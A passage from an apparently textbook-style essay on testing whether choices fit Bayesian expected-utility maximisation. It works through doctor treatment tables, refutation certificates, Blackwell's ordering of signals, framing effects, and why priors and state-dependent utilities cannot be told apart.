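The natural restriction is to rule out doctors who want to leave the ill untreated. Let B be the benefit of treating an ill patient, u(treat, ill) − u(don't treat, ill), and let C be the cost of treating a healthy one, u(don't treat, healthy) − u(treat, healthy). (These letters have nothing to do with the doctors of the same names.) The observer assumes that both are positive, but not how large they are. NIAS contains only differences between actions within a state, so the four utilities enter only through B and C:

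P(treat, ill) × B ≥ P(treat, healthy) × C,

P(don't treat, healthy) × C ≥ P(don't treat, ill) × B.

Multiplying both stakes by the same number changes nothing, so only the ratio B/C matters. The inequality for treating sets a lower limit on it, and the inequality for not treating sets an upper limit:

| | Lower limit on B/C | Upper limit on B/C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 0.14/0.24 ≈ 0.58 | 0.56/0.06 ≈ 9.33 | passes |
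| Table B | 0.35/0.24 ≈ 1.46 | 0.35/0.06 ≈ 5.83 | passes |
| Table C | 0.35/0.06 ≈ 5.83 | 0.35/0.24 ≈ 1.46 | fails |

Doctor B passes exactly when a missed illness is between 1.46 and 5.83 times as bad as a needless treatment. The doctor therefore failed when the two errors were equally bad and passed when a missed illness was twice as bad.

These limits correspond to probabilities of illness. A doctor with stakes B and C should treat when the probability of illness is above C/(B + C). This threshold is 41% when B/C is 1.46 and 15% when B/C is 5.83, and these are Doctor B's two revealed posteriors. In general, the stakes fit the data if the threshold lies between the share of untreated patients who were ill and the share of treated patients who were ill.

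For Doctor C, the inequalities are 0.06B − 0.35C ≥ 0 and 0.35C − 0.24B ≥ 0. Adding them cancels the cost of needless treatment and leaves

−0.18B ≥ 0,

which is impossible because B is positive. The 0.18 is the gain from reversing every decision, which would turn Table C into Table B.

Let p be the share of ill patients the doctor treats and q the share of healthy patients the doctor treats. B/C must lie between a lower limit of (0.7/0.3) × q/p and an upper limit of (0.7/0.3) × (1 − q)/(1 − p). The lower limit is below the upper one exactly when p is greater than q. So with two actions and two states, a doctor who uses both actions passes the test for some positive stakes if and only if he or she treats the ill at a higher rate than the healthy. The prior cancels out of this comparison, so a mistaken prior would change the range of stakes but not the result of the test.

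A wider gap between p and q also widens the range of stakes that fit the data. The data in Table A fit any stakes from 0.58 to 9.33. If a doctor never made a mistake, the choices would fit any positive stakes. Someone who knows the state doesn't have to weigh one error against the other, so the choices wouldn't reveal the doctor's priorities.

*Bayesian Identification*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, shows that an observer can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choices under two informational treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. One treatment is enough if the observer knows the signal structure.

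### Stakes that are the same for different people

Stakes may also differ from patient to patient. A doctor may treat the young more readily than the old because the young are more often ill or because the doctor cares more about them. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, examines this problem for judges who decide which defendants to release before trial without knowing who will fail to appear in court. If every characteristic of a defendant may directly affect the judge's utility, any pattern of decisions is consistent with expected-utility maximisation.

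Rambachan makes the hypothesis testable with an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that certain characteristics affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. For example, a judge might be harsher to defendants of one race out of prejudice, but consider past misconduct only because it helps predict future misconduct. The observer also needs a limit on how often the detained defendants would have failed to appear if released, since nobody sees what they would have done.

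The doctor's thresholds show why this works. Suppose Table B describes Doctor B's morning patients, of whom 41% of the treated and 15% of the untreated were ill. In the afternoon, when more patients are ill, the figures are 70% and 50%. The data from each half of the day pass the test separately, with a threshold between 15% and 41% in the morning and between 50% and 70% in the afternoon. But if the time of day has no effect on the stakes, the threshold must be the same in both, and no single threshold fits because the untreated afternoon patients were more often ill than the treated morning patients.

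Rambachan looks for this kind of misranking in judges' decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. He allows utilities and private information to differ across judges, and estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear.

### One utility for each prize

A prize utility U(x) makes the test stricter only if more than one action-state pair gives the same prize. If every pair gave a different prize, U(x) would restrict utility no more than u(a,ω) does.

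Take again the doctor who earns the same bonus for either kind of right decision and cares only about the bonus. Let Δ be the utility of the bonus minus the utility of nothing, which may be positive or negative. For Table B, NIAS requires

(0.24 − 0.35)Δ ≥ 0 and (0.35 − 0.06)Δ ≥ 0.

For Doctor B, −0.11Δ and 0.29Δ must both be at least zero, and at least one must be positive. Only Δ = 0 meets the first condition, but it makes both terms zero, so Doctor B fails. Doctor C fails for the same reason, with −0.29Δ and 0.11Δ. Doctor A passes with any positive Δ, because both coefficients, 0.10 and 0.50, are positive.

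With more prizes and actions, the observer needs a systematic method. For a switch from a to b, let D_ab(x) be how much more often the decision maker gets prize x by keeping a than by replacing it with b, as a share of all occasions. If x(a,ω) is the prize that a yields in state ω, then

D_ab(x) = Σ_{ω: x(a,ω)=x} P(a,ω) − Σ_{ω: x(b,ω)=x} P(a,ω).

NIAS then becomes Σ_x D_ab(x)U(x) ≥ 0 for every switch. The decision maker gets exactly one prize on each occasion, with or without the switch, so the D_ab(x) sum to zero over the prizes. Adding a constant to every utility therefore does not affect whether the inequalities hold, and neither does multiplying every utility by a positive number.

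Caplin and Martin point out that standard methods of linear programming can determine whether such a system has a solution. These methods deal with equations and weak inequalities, so the strict inequality needs separate treatment. One way is to rescale the utilities. If no left-hand side is negative and at least one is positive, their sum is positive, and we can multiply the utilities by whatever number makes the sum equal to 1. The linear programme is therefore to find numbers U(x) that satisfy

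Σ_x D_ab(x)U(x) ≥ 0 for every switch from a to b,

Σ_{a≠b} Σ_x D_ab(x)U(x) = 1.

A person who is indifferent between all prizes cannot satisfy the last line, because the sum would be zero. For the list of four lines hiding $1 to $4, the programme has four unknowns, twelve inequalities and one equation, and a computer can solve it immediately.

Sometimes there is no need to search for a utility function. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, by Caplin and colleagues, analyses experiments in which each prize is a chance of winning a fixed sum of money. If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning. If we also set the utility of the money at 100, a 40% chance has an expected utility of 40 and a 70% chance has one of 70. The only remaining assumption is that the subject prefers winning the money to winning nothing.

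### The utilities that fit

Between these extremes, the data often limit the utilities without fixing them. Caplin and colleagues give an example in *Revealed Bayesian Learning* with two equally likely states and three prizes. A bet on state 1 wins a good prize in state 1 and a bad one in state 2, and a bet on state 2 does the reverse. A safe action yields a middling prize in both states. The joint table is:

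| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bet on state 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Safe action | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When this person bets on state 2, it occurs 80% of the time, so an 80% chance of the good prize must be at least as attractive as the middling prize. When the person plays safe, state 2 occurs 60% of the time, so the middling prize must be at least as attractive as a 60% chance of the good one. Setting the good prize at 1 and the bad prize at 0, we get

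0.6 ≤ U(middling) ≤ 0.8.

The observer did not have to assume which prize was good. The person bets on state 1 only when that bet is certain to win, so no other prize can be better than the prize for winning. The remaining inequalities rule out every tie except indifference among all three prizes.

The inequalities are linear, so any average of two utility functions that satisfy them also satisfies them. The utilities that fit therefore form a single region without gaps, here the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. Caplin and colleagues describe such regions using cones, which are sets that contain every sum and every positive multiple of their members. They build one cone from the changes in prizes that switching would cause, and another from the utilities that would make none of those changes an improvement. They credit this approach to Caplin and Martin (2021), *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown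 Experiments*.

### Refutation certificates for unranked prizes

If the linear programme has no solution, the observer can give a proof that others can check without trusting a computer. For Doctor C, adding two inequalities produced a contradiction. *Ranking Function Synthesis for Linear Lasso Programs* (2014), a paper on proving that computer programs stop, explains Theodore Motzkin's general principle that a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some positive combination of them yields a contradiction. The weights in that combination are a *refutation certificate*. They may be hard to find, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

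If the observer does not know which prizes the decision maker prefers, the certificate takes the form given by Stiemke's theorem, an older result that *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) uses to prove the minimax theorem of game theory. For prize utilities, it implies that the table fails if and only if there are weights w_ab, all of them positive, such that

Σ_{a≠b} w_ab D_ab(x) = 0 for every prize x.

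In words, some mixture that includes every possible switch would leave the distribution of prizes unchanged.

Such weights rule out every utility function because a mixture of switches that does not affect the prizes cannot affect expected utility. The weighted gains and losses from the switches must therefore cancel out, so either some switch makes the decision maker better off or none of them makes any difference.

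Whenever the table fails, Farkas's lemma guarantees that the weights exist. For any given switch, no utility function satisfies all the inequalities and makes that switch's inequality strict. The lemma therefore gives a combination of switches that cancels out for every prize, with a positive weight on the given switch and nonnegative weights on the others. Adding up these combinations, one for each switch, gives a combination in which every weight is positive.

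We can scale the weights down until they describe a plan the decision maker could carry out, in which they take b instead of a on a fraction w_ab of the occasions when they would have taken a. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* calls such a plan a deviation rule, and proves that for given utilities a joint table has no rationalisation exactly when some deviation rule would do better on average. When the utilities are unknown, the same plan has to work for every possible utility function.

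A particularly simple certificate refutes Caplin and Martin's example of a person who clicks each line half the time in both states, although x₁ is on the top line 80% of the time. As shares of all occasions, the changes in prizes are:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping top rather than switching to bottom | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 |
| Keeping bottom rather than switching to top | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |

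With a weight of 1 on each row, both columns sum to zero. Reversing every click would still give the person each prize half the time.

The weights need not be equal. The person who clicks the top line in 70% of cases when x₁ is there, and never when it is not, would raise the chance of getting x₁ by 4 percentage points by switching every bottom click to the top, and lower it by 56 points by switching every top click to the bottom. With a weight of 14 on the first switch and 1 on the second, these changes cancel, since 14 × 4 = 56, so a preference for either prize is inconsistent with the choices. For Doctor B with the bonus, the weights are 29 on the switch away from treating and 11 on the switch away from not treating, because 29 × 0.11 = 11 × 0.29.

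Every switch must have a positive weight. The person described earlier can read only the top of four lines and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Replacing the second line with the third would not change how often this person gets each prize, so that switch cancels by itself. This shows only that the person has no reason to prefer one of these two lines to the other. Switching away from the top line would still be a clear loss, so the person passes the test.

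Certificates also show that a decision maker who always takes the same action can fail the test. Caplin and Martin set such people aside because we can trivially explain them by making their action the best one. This works if each action and state can have its own utility, but with prize utilities it depends on the prior. If x₁ is equally likely to be on either line, a person who always clicks the top line would get the same mixture of prizes from the bottom line. Both switches then leave the mixture of prizes unchanged, so no prize utility makes either inequality strict.

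### Refutation certificates for ranked prizes

When the prizes are sums of money, the observer can usually assume that more is better. If the prizes are numbered from best to worst, then U(x₁) > U(x₂) > … > U(x_K). These inequalities already exclude indifference between prizes, so we no longer need to require a strict NIAS inequality. The system now combines weak inequalities from NIAS with strict ones from the ranking. Motzkin's theorem applies to such systems, and *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011) notes that a version of it also covers the results of Farkas and Stiemke.

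In this case the table fails if and only if there are weights w_ab, none of them negative, for which

Σ_{a≠b} w_ab × (D_ab(x₁) + … + D_ab(x_k)) ≤ 0 for every k from 1 to K − 1,

with a strict inequality for at least one k. The sum in brackets is how much more often the decision maker gets one of the k best prizes by keeping a. So the condition is that some mixture of switches would move probability towards better prizes without moving any towards worse ones. Everyone who agrees with the ranking would gain from the mixture, whatever the exact utilities, so at least one of the switches in it must be an improvement.

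Knowing how a person ranks the outcomes can refute the hypothesis when the choices alone would not. For example, a student might get every question wrong on a true-or-false test that pays money for right answers. If the student wants the money, a single switch is enough to refute the hypothesis, because answering "false" wherever the student answered "true" would turn wrong answers into right ones.

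With three or more prizes, a certificate may have to combine several switches, none of which is clearly an improvement by itself. If we exchange the last two rows of the table of bets above, the person bets on state 2 when it is 60% likely and plays safe when it is 80% likely. Betting at 80% instead would bring more good prizes but also more bad ones, while playing safe at 60% would bring fewer of both. Without knowing the utility of the middling prize, the observer cannot tell whether either switch alone would help.

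But suppose the person makes the bet on every occasion when they would have played safe, and plays safe on a randomly chosen half of the occasions when they would have bet on state 2. The prizes change as follows:

| | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed choices | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| After the switches | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The person gets the middling prize as often as before, so its utility no longer matters, but gets the good prize instead of the bad one on a twentieth of all occasions. The weights of 1 and ½ therefore prove that nobody who ranks the prizes in this order could have made the original choices while maximising expected utility. *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis* (Border, 1992) had earlier proved a similar result, that a choice function either fits expected utility or, for some prior, is worse than an alternative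 that was available in advance.

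## How many mistakes can a Bayesian make, and what does a pass reveal?

Doctor A makes the wrong decision for one patient in five and still passes the test, because a Bayesian with imperfect information cannot avoid mistakes. Much worse records can also pass. If a right decision has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, a doctor who learns nothing and never treats anybody passes despite missing every illness, because 70% of the patients are healthy.

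### Errors that pass

The person described earlier clicks the top line 90% of the time when prize x₁ is there and 70% of the time when it is on the bottom, with x₁ equally likely to be on either line. This person passes because they click the top line more often when x₁ is there, even though they find x₁ only 30% of the time when it is on the bottom. They would still pass if they clicked the top line 89% of the time when x₁ was on the bottom, and so found it there only 11% of the time.

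The number of options matters as well, because a success rate means little until we know what the person could have achieved without any information. Caplin and Martin's model covers what they call "needle in a haystack" choices, with one good prize among many equally bad ones. Suppose there are 100 lines and the good prize is equally likely to be on any of them. Someone who can read only the top line takes it if the prize is there, and otherwise picks one of the other lines at random. This person finds the prize 2% of the time, half of those times on the top line and half by guessing. The choices pass, because the person rejects the top line only when the prize is not there, and the other 99 lines are then equally good bets. Doctor B, by contrast, is right 59% of the time but fails with utilities of 1 and 0.

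### The blind-switch bound

That comparison gives a lower limit on expected utility, the condition called No Improving Blind Switches. Adding up the NIAS inequalities for replacing each action a with one fixed action b gives its exact form:

Σ_a Σ_ω P(a,ω)u(a,ω) ≥ Σ_ω μ(ω)u(b,ω).

The left side is the expected utility of the actual choices, and the right side is the expected utility of taking b every time. Caplin and Martin also require that, for at least one action, the actual choices do strictly better than taking that action every time. That follows from NIAS too, because if every action, taken every time, did as well as the actual choices, none of the NIAS inequalities could be strict.

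The bound depends heavily on the prior. If x₁ is always on the top line, a person who wants it may never miss it.

Choices that meet the bound can still fail NIAS badly. Suppose the doctor with three drugs for three equally common illnesses still treats illness 1 correctly, but gives drug 3 to 99% of patients with illness 2 and drug 2 to 99% of patients with illness 3. The doctor cures 34% of all patients, which meets the bound because it is slightly more than the 33% cured by giving everyone the same drug. But swapping drugs 2 and 3 would raise the cure rate to 99%.

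### Two kinds of framing effect

The presentation of options often affects how people choose. Caplin and Martin's model permits two such effects, one from an option's position and the other from how likely each position is to hold the best prize.

In their example of the effect of position, a person reads only the top of four lines and takes it only if it holds $3 or $4. If the $4 prize is on top, the person always gets it. If it is on the second line, the top line is equally likely to hold $1, $2 or $3. The person rejects the top line in two of those three cases and then picks the second line a third of the time, so the chance of getting the $4 is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 22%.

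Moving the prize down one line therefore cuts the chance that the person takes it from 100% to 22%, even though they like money just as much as before. The person earns about $3.17 on average, compared with $2.50 for someone who always takes the same line and $4 for someone who reads every line.

For the other effect, suppose there are two lines, and a quick glance lets someone identify the line with x₁ correctly 70% of the time. When x₁ is equally likely to be on either line, the person should trust the glance, and gets x₁ 70% of the time wherever it is. Now suppose the person knows that x₁ is on the top line 80% of the time. The glance correctly suggests the bottom line on 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of all occasions, and wrongly suggests it on 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. The top line is therefore the better choice even when the glance suggests the bottom one, so the person should always click the top line.

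When x₁ is on the bottom, the person finds it 70% of the time in the first environment and never in the second. The screen and the person's eyesight may be the same in both environments; only the frequency of the other screens has changed.

Caplin and Martin found both effects in a laboratory experiment, and they think the second may also influence how hard people try. For example, if the first answer on a multiple-choice test were always correct, a student could get full marks without reading the questions.

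### The least that the decision maker learned

If choices pass, the observer can ask what the decision maker knew. This requires a way to compare signals, and the standard one comes from the statistician David Blackwell. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one signal is at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision maker can expect at least as much utility from using the first as from using the second.

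Equivalently, one signal is less informative than another if we could produce it by adding noise to the other. Suppose a clerk copies the scan results for the doctor and gets some of them wrong at random. The clerk's copy is a *garbling* of the scan, and no doctor could do better with the copy than with the original.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of signals unranked. One such pair is the scan and the unmistakable sign that one ill patient in five shows. For the ordinary treatment, with utilities of 1 and 0, a doctor with only the scan is right for 80% of patients, and a doctor with only the sign is right for 76%. But an operation might be worth 1 if the patient is ill and −3 if the patient is healthy, so that a doctor should operate only if the probability of illness is above 75%. The doctor with the scan never operates, because a cloudy result raises the probability only to 63%.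 The doctor with the sign operates on the 6% of patients who show it and gains 0.06 per patient on average. Each signal is therefore better for one of the two decisions.

An observer who sees only the actions can still find a least informative signal structure that fits. The doctor chose the action based on a signal, possibly with some randomisation, so the action is a garbling of the signal and cannot contain more information about the patient than the signal did. Caplin and Dean use this argument to prove that every signal structure that fits a table is at least as informative as the one with the revealed posteriors.

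This structure is the set of cards from the proof of the NIAS theorem, except that two actions with the same revealed posterior can share a card. Caplin and colleagues call the structure the revealed experiment. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (2023) uses the same idea in a related model.

Doctor A's revealed experiment is equivalent to the scan, so Doctor A's information is worth at least as much as the scan for any decision about these patients. It could be worth more. If Doctor A treats some patients because of the unmistakable sign and the rest because of cloudy scans, that information is worth 0.06 per patient in deciding whether to operate, while the scan alone is worth nothing.

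### The most that the decision maker learned

If the decision maker maximises expected utility, there is also an upper limit on how informative the signals can be. Starting from the revealed experiment, the observer can replace the 63% belief about treated patients with several beliefs that average 63%. This replacement, called a mean-preserving spread, makes the signals more informative. But treating must still be the best action at each new belief, because otherwise a maximiser would not have treated those patients.

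With utilities of 1 and 0, Doctor A must have thought each treated patient at least 50% likely to be ill, and each untreated patient at most 50% likely. Spreading the beliefs as far apart as these limits allow gives:

| Belief that the patient is ill | Action | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Treat | 0.10 |
| 50% | Treat | 0.28 |
| 50% | Don't treat | 0.12 |
| 0% | Don't treat | 0.50 |

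These beliefs would produce Table A exactly, and more informative signals could not. So Doctor A was certain about at most 60% of the patients. The error rate implies the same limit. A maximiser with these utilities never makes a decision that is more likely to be wrong than right, so decisions about patients the doctor was unsure of are wrong at most half the time. For 20% of all decisions to be wrong, the doctor must have been unsure about at least 40% of patients. For the operation, the most informative signals would be worth 0.10 per patient, so what Doctor A knew was worth between 0 and 0.10.

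The limits change with the utilities. The highest ratio that fits Table A would make a missed illness 9.33 times as bad as a needless treatment. At that ratio, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of illness is above 10%. The untreated patients average 10% and none of them can be above it, so the doctor must have believed that each one had exactly a 10% chance of being ill. The observer therefore learns that the doctor could not tell the untreated patients apart.

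In *Rationalizable Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) generalise this kind of inference. They ask what an analyst can infer about someone's learning by requiring only that it could have led a Bayesian to the observed choices. The working-paper version refines Blackwell's mean-preserving spread to take account of optimality, the check applied to Doctor A above. Caplin and colleagues call the result a mean and optimality preserving spread in their earlier slides. Without the optimality requirement, any signal structure at least as informative as the revealed experiment would fit, including one that showed the doctor exactly who was ill.

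### How further assumptions narrow the possibilities

The 2025 paper also shows that stronger assumptions about how people learn let the analyst infer more. The strongest assumption in the slides is *fixed learning*, under which a person sees the same signals whatever the payoffs. The assumption would suit someone who learns from market prices or by watching other people.

The slides extend the earlier example with two equally likely states and three actions: betting on state 1, betting on state 2 and playing safe. The same person also chooses between the two bets alone, and in that case bets on each state half the time and wins 80% of the time with either bet. When the safe action is available, the person bets on each state a quarter of the time and plays safe the other half. The bet on state 1 then always wins, and the bet on state 2 wins 80% of the time.

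We can find the beliefs if we rank all occasions by how likely the person thinks state 1 is. A maximiser bets on state 2 when this probability is lowest. With only the two bets available, the person bets on state 2 on the lowest half of the occasions, and state 1 occurs on 20% of them. With the safe action available, the person bets on state 2 on only the lowest quarter, and state 1 again occurs on 20% of them. The next quarter must also average 20%. No belief in that quarter can be lower than any in the first, so the person must have believed exactly 20% throughout the lower half.

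When the safe action is available and the person holds a 20% belief, they take it half the time and bet on state 2 the other half. The two actions must therefore be equally good at that belief, so the middling prize is worth exactly 0.8. The second problem alone allowed any value from 0.6 to 0.8. On another quarter of occasions, the person must be certain of state 1, because the bet on it never loses. On the last quarter, the beliefs must average 60% and lie between 50% and 80%, and only their spread within that range remains undetermined.

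This precision depends on assuming that the signals do not change, which may be wrong. People who can choose how closely to look might look more or less closely once a safe action is available. The data would then be consistent with more combinations of beliefs and utilities.

### Which of two sources of information is better?

An observer may want to know whether people are better informed in one setting than in another. In *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments*, Caplin and Martin give a necessary and sufficient condition for every signal structure that fits the choices in one setting to be more valuable than every one that fits the choices in the other.

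We can compare signals without observing them. If the person acts optimally, the value of any signal structure that fits the data equals the expected utility of the observed choices, Σ_a Σ_ω P(a,ω)u(a,ω). This sum does not depend on the beliefs behind the choices. Its only unknowns are the utilities, which NIAS restricts.

Caplin and Martin (2020), in *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, apply the idea to health insurance. Employees choose between a cheaper plan, in which they pay more of their own costs before the insurance starts, and a more expensive one. About half the time, the expensive plan also gives better access to doctors. A policymaker can have the plans described in the usual wording or in plain language. In their invented example, the shares of employees who choose the cheaper plan are:

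| | Same doctors | Better doctors in the expensive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language | 90% | 70% |

Plain language isn't an obvious improvement, because the cheaper plan may not always be the right choice. The employees may value good doctors, and the policymaker doesn't know how much.

Let α be the advantage of the cheaper plan when the doctors are the same, and β the advantage of the expensive plan when its doctors are better. Suppose the two situations are equally common. Under plain language, employees choose the expensive plan when the doctors are the same in 5% of all choices, and when its doctors are better in 15%. These choices are optimal only if 0.15β is at least 0.05α, so β must be at least a third of α. The other NIAS inequalities imply that α and β are positive, unless the employees are indifferent between all the plans.

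Under the usual wording, employees choose the cheaper plan less often when the doctors are the same, which loses α in 5% of all choices. But they choose the expensive plan more often when its doctors are better, which gains β in 25% of all choices. Since β is at least α/3, the total gain is at least 0.083α, which is more than the loss of 0.05α. The usual wording is therefore better for every utility function that fits the choices.

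Blackwell's ordering gives the same answer. Randomly switching 3% of the choices of the cheaper plan and 63% of the choices of the expensive one under the usual wording would reproduce the choices made under plain language, so the plain-language choices are a garbling of the others. Caplin and Martin prove that such a garbling is always enough to rank two settings.

A signal doesn't always have to be a garbling of another to be worth less. Suppose one doctor uses only the scan and another only the unmistakable sign, and both earn a bonus for each right decision. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, but the scan is worth more to anyone who wants the bonus because it gives 80% right decisions instead of 76%.

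Caplin and Martin calculate that in the insurance setting the observer can identify the better wording in two-thirds of all the data sets that fit the model. The method assumes that the wording doesn't change what people want from a plan. It also leaves out the effort of reading the descriptions, so employees might prefer a wording that led to slightly worse choices but was much quicker to read.

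### Passing without maximising

All these conclusions about value assume that the decision maker really does maximise expected utility, and a pass cannot establish that. Suppose a doctor has the original scan and utilities of 1 and 0, and updates correctly, but then treats patients in proportion to their probability of illness. This doctor treats 63% of the patients with cloudy scans and 10% of those with clear ones. A maximiser would treat everyone with a cloudy scan and nobody with a clear one. The result is:

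| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.157 | 0.143 |
| Untreated | 0.143 | 0.557 |

The doctor passes, since 0.157 and 0.557 are both more than 0.143. A Bayesian with a less accurate scan could have made the same choices. The observer would attribute the doctor's errors to poor information and conclude that nobody with that information could be right for more than 71% of patients. In fact, the doctor could have been right for 80% with this scan, but didn't use all the information in it.

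The lower limit on what the doctor knew still holds, because an action is a garbling of the signal however badly the doctor chooses. But the upper limit fails, and so does any ranking that assumes the doctor used the information well. A pass shows only that a Bayesian could have made these choices, and the doctor may have reasoned differently. The doctor in this example only just passes the test. If the scan came out cloudy for 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy, the same habit would fail, because only 45% of the treated patients would be ill.

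## What has failed when the test fails?

A failure is a more definite result than a pass. Unless a small sample has misrepresented the true frequencies, a failure means that no Bayesian expected-utility maximiser with accurate expectations and one of the allowed utility functions could have produced the table. It does not show which of these assumptions is false. Doctor B, who fails with utilities of 1 and 0, may be wrong about how common the illness is, or may reach the right decision and then tick the wrong box. The records may also combine the decisions of two different doctors.

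### A wrong prior

Suppose Doctor B trained in a hospital where half the patients with this complaint were ill, and still believes that half of them are. The doctor knows how often each signal occurs among the ill and among the healthy, and updates correctly from the wrong starting point. Write m for the believed probability of illness. The argument that led to NIAS still works with m in place of the true prior, because the doctor weighs each state by its believed probability. Doctor B treats 80% of the ill and 50% of the healthy, so with utilities of 1 and 0 these choices are optimal if

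0.8m ≥ 0.5(1 − m) and 0.5(1 − m) ≥ 0.2m.

Treating is the right response to a "treat" card if m is at least 0.385, and not treating is the right response to the other card if m is at most 0.714. Table B is therefore consistent with any belief from 0.385 to 0.714, but not with the true figure of 0.3.

This defence keeps Bayes' rule and expected utility but gives up rational expectations. The defence is reasonable for a doctor who has just moved from another hospital, but less so for an experienced one, unless the doctor gets poor feedback. A healthy patient who takes the treatment and feels fine a week later looks much like a patient who was cured, so a doctor who treats 59% of patients might go on overestimating how common the illness is for years.

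A wrong prior cannot explain every failure. For Doctor C, with the same utilities, treating would require m to be at least 0.714 and not treating would require it to be at most 0.385, so no value of m can account for both choices.

### Why the prior and the utilities cannot be separated

The same choices could also come from a doctor with an accurate prior and different utilities. After a signal s, a doctor with believed prior m(ω) ranks the actions by

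Σ_ω m(ω)π(s|ω)u(a,ω).

(Dividing by the believed probability of the signal would give expected utility, but would not change the ranking.) The prior and the utility enter only as the product m(ω)u(a,ω). Now take a second doctor who has the true prior μ(ω) and the utility function

v(a,ω) = m(ω)u(a,ω)/μ(ω).

Then μ(ω)v(a,ω) = m(ω)u(a,ω) for every action and state, so the two doctors rank the actions the same way after every possible signal and produce the same table. Recording more patients or giving both doctors a better scan would not distinguish them. By the same argument, any table that fits the true prior with some state-dependent utility also fits every other prior that gives each state a positive probability, with the utilities adjusted to match.

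For the doctor who believes half the patients are ill, the formula multiplies the utilities for ill patients by 0.5/0.3 and those for healthy patients by 0.5/0.7. The new utilities describe a doctor who knows that 30% are ill and thinks a missed illness is 2.33 times as bad as a needless treatment.

This also explains why the prior cancelled when the observer assumed only that treating the ill is a gain and treating the healthy a loss. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number never changes which action is better in that state. So if the observer restricts only which action is better in each state, v is allowed whenever u is, and the result of the test is the same for every positive prior. This holds for any number of states and actions.

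Rambachan credits Daniel Martin and Philip Marx with showing that this kind of data cannot identify priors and utilities separately. This matters for research on discrimination because an employer who dislikes a group may hire the same people as one who wrongly thinks its members are less productive. In *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, Martin and Marx (2022) derive conditions on average outcomes that reveal prejudice whatever employers learned about individual applicants. But because the data cannot separate priors from utilities, a finding of prejudice still depends on what the employers believed about the groups beforehand.

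Prize utilities help because v usually gives the same prize a different utility in each state. If Doctor B cares only about a bonus for right decisions, a wrong prior can explain Table B, but no utility for the bonus can explain it at the true prior. This works only if the bonus is worth the same to the doctor whether the patient is ill or healthy.

### The same problem with bets

Decision theorists have long known of this difficulty in betting. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives people's beliefs from the bets they prefer. This assumes that money is worth the same to them whatever happens. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, later printed in a book by the economist Jacques Drèze as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*.

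Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through an example that Aumann sketched. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks her chance is even, but money would be worth only half as much to him without her. He will bet as if her chance were two in three and money were worth the same to him either way, because probability times value is 0.5 × 1 if she lives and 0.5 × 0.5 if she dies, a ratio of two to one. In one of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would give up all worldly concerns if his wife died, and would then prefer less money to more. Savage's method would rank her death as less likely than an impossible event.

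Savage admitted in his reply that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, quotes this remark and describes an early view among theorists that the problem hardly matters because both descriptions predict the same bets. He responds that people often want to know an expert's beliefs for their own purposes. The difference would also matter to anyone trying to change what Doctor B does. Publishing the true rate of illness should correct a doctor with a wrong prior, but would have no effect on one who already knew the rate and dreaded missing an illness.

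Drèze, Edi Karni and others have proposed solutions that use less ordinary kinds of choice data, but Tsakas reports that none has become standard. Some of Karni's methods approach the true beliefs only as the payments become arbitrarily large. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler represent preferences that depend on events by expected utility. The probabilities in this representation are not unique, and they offer an economic reason for selecting one set. Baccelli concludes from a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices.

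Tsakas's own method adds a second uncertain fact, which the person has no reason to care about once the original state is known. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. He is in a drug trial, and she knows he has an even chance of getting the placebo. Suppose she thinks he has a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo and 30% on the drug. She should then believe that he got the placebo with probability 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he does not. Bets can reveal these two numbers because, once she knows whether he recovered, money is worth the same to her whichever treatment he got.

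If r is her overall probability of recovery, then 0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) must equal 0.5, so r is 0.2. Her probability of recovery on the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25/0.5, or 10%, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial. The method works only if she updates by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas says researchers could adjust it for people who don't, given other data on how they update.

### Random error

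Someone may know the state perfectly and still take the wrong action now and then, through haste or a slip of the hand. Suppose this happens 20% of the time in both states, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Whether such a person passes depends on the prior:

| Probability of the common state | Took its action: right and wrong | Took the other action: right and wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
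| 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.10 | passes |
| 0.9 | 0.72 and 0.02 | 0.08 and 0.18 | fails |

When one state has a probability of 0.9 and the person errs 20% of the time, they usually take the action meant for the rare state by mistake. If they always took the other action, they would be right 90% of the time instead of 80%. In general, if e is the error rate and μ the probability of the common state, the person passes the test when (1 − e)(1 − μ) ≥ eμ. This simplifies to e ≤ 1 − μ, so the error rate must not exceed the probability of the rarer state.

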